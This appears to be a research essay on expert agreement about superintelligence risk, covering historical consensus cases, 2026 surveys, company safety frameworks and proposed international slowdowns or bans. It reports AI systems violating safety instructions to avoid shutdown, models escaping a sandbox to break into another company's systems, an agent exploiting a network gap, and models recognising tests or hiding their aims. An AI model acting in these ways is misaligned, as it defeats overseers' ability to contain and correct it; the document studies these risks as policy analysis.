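Changes to the genes of an embryo can pass to all its descendants. In December 2015, a few months after Chinese researchers reported the first edited human embryos, the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on editing human genes. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing International Summit Statement* said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to create a child until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

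These conditions closely resemble those in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which also require both safety and public support. The summit's organising committee wrote them, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* points out that the meeting was not designed to produce consensus. The committee named no one to decide when society had agreed, and it had no power to punish scientists who went ahead anyway.

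In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Neither condition had been met, because safer ways to prevent HIV infection already existed and society had not agreed to the work. The news broke just before a second summit, in Hong Kong, whose organisers condemned the work as irresponsible.

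The condition had some effect, since He worked largely in secret and scientists around the world condemned him at once, but it did not prevent the births. Chinese guidelines already forbade what he did, though they carried no serious penalties. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. NIH enforced the recombinant DNA rules by withholding grants, but that would not have stopped He, who had raised his own money, according to Chinese investigators.

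A consensus condition therefore needs someone to decide when it has been met and to stop people who do not wait. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition, which implies enforcement. That enforcement would have to work in advance, because punishing a developer would be little use if a superintelligence had already escaped control.

### Eight cases and a weak base rate

The table gives dates for these cases and for the four in which experts agreed early. A serious accident is one that killed people or destroyed a reactor.

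| Case | Hazard known | Agreement | Delay in years | Serious accident first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers (US) | 1816 | 1915, on a code | 99 | Yes, thousands |
| Nuclear meltdown (US) | 1957 | About 1982, on methods | 25 | Yes |
| Pathogen research | 2011 | None by 2026 | 15 so far | Disputed |
| Heritable genome editing | 2015 | 2015, on waiting; broken in 2018 | Under 1 | No |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | 1975, on containment | 4 | No |
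| Atmospheric ignition | 1942 | By 1945, on going ahead | 3 | No |
| Mirror life | 2024 | 2024, on not building it | Under 1 | No |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | 1994 | 2024, on standards | 30 | No |

Experts reached some agreement before any serious accident in five of the eight cases. One of the five is genome editing, where the agreement did not stop the first person determined to ignore it. Only atmospheric ignition involved the kind of agreement that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires, so by that standard the base rate is one in eight.

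The sample is also far from random. Historians write about technologies that caused disasters or seemed to narrowly avoid them, and rarely about the many hazards that engineers dealt with quietly. Half of these cases are on the list because agreement came early, and half because it came late or failed, so the mix is almost no evidence of how often each happens. Even a random sample of eight would be too small for a precise estimate. If agreement came early in four of the eight, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 16% to 84%.

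The dates also depend heavily on judgment. The delay for encryption is 30 years counting from 1994, but eight counting from NIST's competition. The delay for boilers could be 10, 80 or 99 years. Someone could date concern about mirror life to earlier speculation, or deny that 38 signers amount to a scientific consensus. Anyone who uses these cases as a base rate for AI should try several ways of coding them, and be ready to revise the result substantially when there is better evidence about AI itself.

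## What AI experts agree on in 2026

Most AI experts accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They also broadly agree on what researchers should study and on many of the precautions developers should take. They disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is, and none of the main reports and surveys shows them agreeing on a plan for building superintelligence safely.

### Three negotiated reports

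Governments set up the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chairs it and 29 governments back it. More than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, published in February 2026. Governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, but Bengio and the other writers decided what went in. Governments therefore have less control over this report than over the IPCC's summaries, which they edit line by line.

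Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement instead of looking for wording that everyone can accept. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. According to the first full edition, from January 2025, some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition still describes experts as divided. These descriptions show the range of opinion, but not how many experts hold each view.

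The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) and appointed its 40 members, from 37 countries, in February 2026. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair it. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, three months after its first meeting, and a brief in September. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

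Members of the UN panel affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning that they were not unanimous. Members do not have to endorse every point, so any one of them may disagree with a particular sentence. The panel also makes no policy recommendations. Bengio says in Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence.

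The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has the narrower purpose of listing research priorities. Singapore's government brought researchers together in May 2026 to update the previous year's list. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. The lead writers based their draft largely on the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities. They sent it to a steering committee and all the participants, then revised it several times in response to comments.

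The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus on technical research, not a policy document. It includes what most participants could support, and its conclusion acknowledges that contributors disagree about how to rank the priorities.

These three reports are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs one, co-chairs another and sat on the steering committee of the third, and the International AI Safety Report was a source for both of the others, so an omission in it could easily have carried over to them. But the contributors do differ in nationality and employer. The UN panel includes Americans, Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian. The Singapore contributors work for competing companies and would have little reason to exaggerate the danger of their own products to protect a shared commercial interest.

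### Agreement that the risk is real

In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel found that developers lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. To avoid being shut down, AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests. Ressa went further at the launch, saying the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high" (UN News, 2026).

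The panel could not say how much AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic, or whether existing rules for AI work in practice. It also could not draw clear conclusions about jobs or economic growth. Its warning about control is more credible because the panel did not treat every risk as established.

Individual experts give similar answers when the question is general enough. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers agreed most strongly, but academics and people in industry also agreed on average. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

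Yet 43% of the same experts agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The statements are consistent, because a researcher can think that a risk deserves serious work and also that the people best known for warning about it exaggerate. But the overlap shows that experts commit to little when they agree that researchers should be concerned.

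Field found that respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that they may be unable to control. For example, 37% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, while 51% expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Respondents' answers hardly changed after they read a short article, in most cases about the dangers of advanced technology, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

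### Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is

For years the standard source on this question was a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The median researcher put a 5% probability on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

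Those answers are now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers gave them before AI agents were in wide use. Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* responding to critics of the method, she described the results as "coming soon."

More recent surveys appear to contradict each other. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. But in February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, published answers from 59 attendees. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues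 also produced high estimates, but for a much less extreme kind of catastrophe and a shorter period.

| Survey | Date of answers | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers, out of 2,778 in the survey | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | By summer 2025 | 3,718 AI researchers who answered this question | Biggest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
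| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | Specialists in this risk, from a panel of 272 | Probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Existential security summit | February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

#### What the surveys asked

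Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the questions. The UCL question was about worry rather than probability, and people often worry most about harms they can already see. A researcher who puts a 5% chance on extinction could still answer "misinformation". The same group of researchers could therefore produce both the 3% result from UCL and the 5% result from AI Impacts.

The UCL figure also looks less striking beside the others from the same survey. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists the topics the team found when it sorted the answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9% and misinformation with 8.8%. Anyone who concludes that researchers are unconcerned about existential risk because 97% did not name it would have to conclude the same about misinformation, which 91% did not name.

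The result also depends on the team's categories, which separate worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about human disempowerment (1.0%) from existential risk. Together, the three cover at most 8.4% of answers, and possibly fewer, because the team could put one answer under several topics and its percentages add up to about 137%. Karanam is right that extinction does not dominate researchers' concerns, but the survey can't show that they consider it unlikely.

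Saeri and colleagues asked experts about catastrophes, such as an event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. A severe cyberattack might meet the financial threshold without threatening humanity's survival. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These chances can't be added together, because the same event could count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues did not apply their consensus rule to these estimates, and found that experts differed sharply over the probability of the worst outcomes.

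Small changes to the wording of a question about extinction can change the answer. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment in any way. Another gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, although this is a special case of the first outcome and so cannot be more probable. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

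The wording of questions about dates had an even larger effect. The researchers put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and the same chance on machines being able to take over every occupation by 2116. The two answers are 69 years apart, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

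Summit respondents understood "permanent disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even after today's humans were gone. The summit's 25% therefore includes some futures that respondents might not call a catastrophe.

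Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the AI Impacts survey in 2023 because he thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people who already feared an existential catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticize surveys that ask for probabilities of catastrophe, arguing that they hide the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. A number such as 5% can look like a measurement even if the person who gave it had never thought about the question.

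That objection is a good reason to ask other questions too, but not to stop asking for probabilities. Someone deciding whether to allow a superintelligence needs to know whether experts think the chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in four, and they can't learn that from a list of the experts' biggest worries.

#### Who answered

If many sceptics declined for Dietterich's reason, the AI Impacts results overstate the field's concern. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. They could compare groups by characteristics such as where people worked, but they didn't know the views of those who never answered, so the check only partly addresses the objection.

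The effect of self-selection can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a paper from March 2026, describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60% on nearly the same question that had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers. The audience was not a sample of AI experts, and the authors note that the wording had changed and that AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. But people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be worried about it already.

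The same applies to the summit, since people rarely become leaders in preventing existential catastrophes if they think such catastrophes are very unlikely. Despite this shared concern, their estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. This is better evidence of disagreement than an equally wide spread across the whole field would be, because unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot explain it.

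A broader panel was more optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. Of these experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A person can expect a good result and still see a substantial risk of disaster, such as 10%.

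The two groups also expect AGI at very different times. The median summit respondent put a 50% chance on AGI by 2033. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. The definitions differ, and a forecast of what a panel will say is not quite a forecast of AGI. But a 17-year gap matters a great deal for judging how much time researchers have to agree on safety.

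### Agreement on what to research

Experts agree more about research. The Singapore contributors divide this research into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. They made the fourth a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

Their more specific priorities address problems developers already have. Some models can tell when someone is testing them, so researchers need tests a model cannot distinguish from real use. Frontier developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so researchers also need ways to check the supervising AI. The contributors also want measures of how far companies have automated their own AI research, and better protection against misuse of models anyone can download and modify.

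It is impressive that employees of rival American and Chinese companies agreed on this list. But the list includes almost everybody's favourite subject, and nobody has to give up money or staff to support it. Experts agree much less when they have to choose among these subjects.

Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel to name the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have named each one, so even the most common choice was named only about twice as often as chance would predict.

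The summit survey showed a similar split over resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents overall leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by a misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later tended to want less. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields that most needed significantly more resources.

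Critics of the summit survey objected that the organisers had chosen people with similar views and had recommended essays arguing for more attention to human takeover. An organiser answered that many respondents had probably formed their opinions earlier. Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently, with some thinking it was about dividing a fixed budget and others about expanding it. The result is weak evidence about AI experts in general, but it shows that people who take extreme risks seriously can want quite different research.

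### Agreement on safety practices

Schuett and colleagues found strong support in 2023 for outside audits and for testing models before release. The Singapore contributors extended this to AI agents. A companion to their main report sets out ten principles that draw on leading developers' practices. For example, an agent should have access only to what it needs for its task, and people should be able to trace its actions and interrupt it.

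Some of these principles are much easier to apply than others. Engineers already have tools for limiting an agent's access, but they are still working out how to manage large groups of interacting agents. The contributors also warn that better methods will achieve little if companies do not use them. They note that some recent incidents were of kinds that researchers had predicted, and had known how to reduce, for years, but agreement among experts had not been enough to make companies act.

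Experts in the Delphi study also agreed about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible, and gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts thought users and members of the public were the most vulnerable but much less responsible.

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly.

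Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. When the median expert rated a group as "extremely vulnerable" (5) to a risk, the ratings met the rule in 81% of cases. When the median was "moderately vulnerable" (3), they met it in only 14%. The rule itself causes part of this difference. A median of 5 means that at least half of the experts chose 5, which is already close to the required 60%, but the median can be 3 even if hardly anybody chose 3. The experts may have been more certain about extreme cases, but the two percentages exaggerate the difference.

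The newer practices, like those experts endorsed in 2023, don't specify what result should make a company stop. The Singapore contributors list defining clear limits for loss of control among the problems researchers still need to solve.

### No agreement on a sufficient plan

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points, to 12%. For misaligned AI, it fell by eight points, to 9%. The panel still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

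These answers suggest that experts expect precautions to help a lot but not make AI safe. The question did not specify any precautions, so each expert could have imagined a different set. Two experts could both expect the risk to halve, for example, with one thinking of strict licensing and the other of better alignment research. The study did not examine which measures would work.

The negotiated reports are more informative about the technical side, and they suggest that adequate methods are lacking. The UN panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The Singapore contributors concluded that mathematical methods for verifying software cannot yet give strong assurances about how frontier models behave. They added that using weaker AI to oversee stronger AI might not work for superhuman systems, and that researchers cannot yet verify that the overseers are aligned.

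At the summit, people who had worked on alignment for years disagreed about how well it was going. Some thought it could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought that current models were meaningfully misaligned and that the same faults in more capable models would threaten humanity's survival. They also disagreed about whether using AI to do alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

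Experts also disagree about when humanity should build AGI. In Field's survey, most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided and some wanted to go as fast as possible. Field found little consensus within or between the professional groups. A plan that allows a decade for research would be useless to a company that intends to build AGI in two years, even if both sides supported every item on the Singapore list.

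As of 2026, experts have therefore not met the condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. If anything, the negotiated reports show some agreement that nobody yet has methods reliable enough for highly autonomous AI. This leaves open whether someone could develop better methods in time.

The UN panel says that governments need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Experts who must approve a superintelligence in advance have the same problem, which could keep the condition from being met.

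In these surveys, pollsters asked experts about worries, probabilities, responsibilities and general precautions, but never asked them to judge a specific plan, so there is no good estimate of how many would accept one. Pollsters could ask this directly, because developers and their critics have both set out how they think AI should become more capable.

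## Competing plans for raising AI capabilities safely

Experts can agree on a plan only if it is detailed enough for them to judge. In his forecasting question on Manifold, McCluskey counts a plan as clear if it is about as specific and actionable as four well-known projects were at a date he chose. He rules out vague assurances of the kind AI companies gave in 2024. None of the four projects had answered all its main questions by that date.

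| Project and date | Settled | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, August 1944 | The basic design of a uranium bomb, and the factories for making uranium and plutonium | Whether a plutonium bomb would work (physicists had just abandoned their first design for one) |
| Apollo, July 1967 | The route to the Moon and the design of the rocket and lander | Whether the rocket and lander would work, since neither had flown, and how to make the crew capsule safe after a fire killed three astronauts |
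| Waymo's driverless cars, about 2020 | Software that could carry passengers around part of the Phoenix area with nobody at the wheel | Whether it would cope with denser cities and worse weather |
| Operation Warp Speed, May 2020 | Funding for several types of COVID-19 vaccine, with manufacturing to start before trials ended | Whether any of the vaccines would work |

A plan can therefore be clear before a major scientific question is answered, as long as people know what they will do next and how they will recognise success. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed also reduced the risk of failure by backing several designs at once. That works less well for superintelligence, because developers may not get a second attempt.

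Waymo is probably the closest comparison. Its engineers could not prove from the code that a car would drive safely, so they collected evidence on the road, where each mistake could hurt only a few people. At first, a human was ready to take over.

McCluskey's second test covers safety, which is separate from clarity. At least two-thirds of well-informed people must agree that the plan's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and they must see little reason to expect that delaying capabilities for more safety research would lower p(doom). The condition about delay is very demanding. A plan with a 5% risk of catastrophe would fail if two more years of research would cut that risk to 3%, even if everyone thought the benefits were worth a 5% risk.

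### Company frameworks and safety cases

Frontier developers mostly propose to keep building more capable systems and to strengthen their safeguards as they go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He also wants legislation, rather than leaving companies to manage the risk alone.

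OpenAI published its own approach, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next:

1. **Research.** The model runs only in isolated environments without internet access, because OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Its strongest models keep trying to break out, to test the barriers.
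2. **Internal use.** Employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a large increase in risk, and relies more on alignment tests, automatic blocking and monitoring.
3. **Public release.** Outside testers examine the most capable models first. OpenAI publishes test results and investigates misuse afterwards.

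OpenAI tightened these rules after two failures. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a research agent used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The software now halts a job automatically if it detects internet access, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a stop.

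Supporters of this approach can point out that companies have stopped when their rules required it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI decided in August that an unreleased model had reached that level for cybersecurity, and it paused as it had promised. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up.

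Both companies are also moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour can emerge at each new level of capability.

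Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. One of its main claims is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. Anthropic gives four arguments for this. Two of them, based on experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests, each support the conclusion that such a flaw is "unlikely". The other two, based on experiments with deliberately flawed training and on a review of how it trained these models, support only the conclusion that it is "somewhat unlikely".

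The combined conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments supports alone, which is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that hid its aims well could make several of the arguments fail at once. The report is still an advance on earlier assurances because a critic can identify the claim they reject and explain why.

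Most critics object that the company decides whether it has met its own standard. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and experts could easily disagree about what is sufficient. An internal OpenAI group makes recommendations, executives accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and put three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. By August it had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders can't rely much on a limit that the company can move, though frequent revision makes sense while a company is still learning.

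The companies plan to let more outsiders examine their work. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards on site. The US government is encouraging something similar through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, auditors can describe what a company does but can't easily fail it.

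Outside auditors also do little about competition, because a company that stops may fall behind. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed that all frontier developers accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

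The two executives would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not propose a level for that limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a monitoring condition could stop development if somebody made it precise. Perplexity would not make it precise, because it measures capability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how easy they are to monitor.

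Anthropic may soon offer more detail. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is writing a policy on the speed of AI research, in addition to its rules for particular models.

### A verified international slowdown

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want governments to remove the competitive pressure. In 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 they followed it with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think should happen instead. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the announcement, they call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In outline, it works like this:

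1. The United States and China declare their large data centres and temporarily stop training new models. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in data centres big enough to declare, by the group's estimate.
2. Training resumes at a slower pace. Companies publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing, though customers' conversations stay private. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others verify that it does.
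3. Because the research is public, more companies and countries catch up, so no small group controls the best systems.
4. If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the data centres built since it began. The race should then restart from roughly where it stopped.
5. In the mid-2030s, when AIs match top human experts at almost every task, countries pause again. These AIs help with alignment research, and the pause can last indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved.
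6. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, instead of 2030 as the group would otherwise expect.

The verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Even with the slowdown, the economy would change very fast by ordinary standards. In the scenario, the US economy nearly doubles every year in the mid-2030s, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs.

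Kokotajlo wants so many years mainly because a misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so developers would get no warning of the failures that matter most. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he said researchers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. He doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks a few years might be enough if they had a large workforce of trustworthy AIs. Without a slowdown, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his reasons are that developers would be rushing and have little experience with the new AIs, and that nobody could follow the AIs' complicated work.

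The group puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his own estimate. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead, and compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and the world avoids catastrophe. These low odds don't count against trying the plan if, as Kokotajlo thinks, every alternative is worse.

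The 15% makes it harder for Plan A to meet McCluskey's safety standard. Someone who thinks that another ten years of research would halve the risk would have to conclude that the plan doesn't meet it. The provision for an indefinite pause helps, since countries could wait until more research stopped reducing the risk, but somebody would still have to decide when they had reached that point.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could improve itself, objects that under Plan A the world keeps building AI chips for years, creating what he calls dry tinder. If the deal then collapsed, companies could race towards superintelligence with far more computing power than they have now. Kokotajlo estimates perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. In Davidson's example, a shortage of chips would have prevented a runaway intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction would have been 10%. The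 extra chips could cause the explosion and raise that risk dramatically.

Plan A's answer is to destroy the new chips if the deal fails. That would have to happen during a crisis between two nuclear powers, which is about the worst time to depend on it. McCluskey gives a different answer in Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026). He expects alignment research to advance during the slowdown, so people would know more when a late explosion began than when an early one did. He also points out that an explosion need not happen as fast as possible. He concludes that the effect of allowing more chips is very uncertain. That seems right, because Davidson and McCluskey describe real effects that work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

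McCluskey largely endorses Plan A, but doubts many of its details. He expects the proposed cap on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on present numbers. Both would also argue about what counts as a robot. He suggests leaving the cap for a later agreement. He also worries more than the AI Futures Project does about secret projects, because the case against them depends on guesses about how much computing power they would need.

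Much of the plan's optimism depends on lie detectors that work on both people and AIs. McCluskey puts the chance that they will be reliable in time at about 70%. Even a perfect lie detector would miss an AI that sincerely but wrongly believed it was aligned.

Others think that publishing research is a mistake. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one commenter argued that open publication would help someone discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware that data-centre inspectors would never see. The commenter would restrict who may learn about advanced methods, as governments do with nuclear weapons. One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. Another participant pointed out that if inspectors from both governments knew of such an algorithm, each government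 could secretly use it. Openness would also help experts reach consensus, because outside experts can hardly agree that a system is safe if they cannot see how its developer trained it.

No government has adopted Plan A. McCluskey thinks the idea is more realistic than most people believe, and that the case against a deal is not obviously stronger than the case against limiting nuclear weapons was in the late 1940s. He is concerned, however, because governments took decades to reach nuclear agreements.

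### Prohibition until safety is shown

Supporters of a ban think that nobody should approach superintelligence until people know how to control it. MIRI holds the strictest version of this view. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, developers can't learn from their mistakes as Waymo did, because nobody would survive the first serious one. Better safeguards at each step would also be falsely reassuring, since safeguards that work on a weaker AI might fail on one capable of defeating them.

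*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, explains how a ban could work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, track advanced chips to enforce the limit, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems. The paper includes the full text of an example agreement with commentary, so its plan for a ban is about as specific as Plan A.

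The researchers acknowledge that the agreement would have drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and the agreement would hurt industry and financial markets. It would also create some new ways for governments to become authoritarian, though the researchers expect this risk to be lower than on the present path. They would accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

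*AI 2040* contains a similar option called Plan S, a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. McCluskey expects Plan S to be less stable than Plan A because countries would give up more economic growth, which would weaken political support, and a secret project would have more time to catch up. He thinks governments would need massive, intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance to slow AI research tenfold, because the boundary between legitimate and forbidden research would be much less clear than it is for human cloning. Governments would also have to act after AI became good enough to enforce the ban but before it became too dangerous, a period he expects to be fairly short.

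Ban supporters can reply that an imperfect pause still gives people more time. The AI Futures Project takes this argument seriously, and a Plan A co-author wrote in the same online discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The choice depends mainly on how long a treaty would last and whether slightly more capable AIs would help researchers make the next ones safe. A ban that collapsed after ten years would help only if people used those years well.

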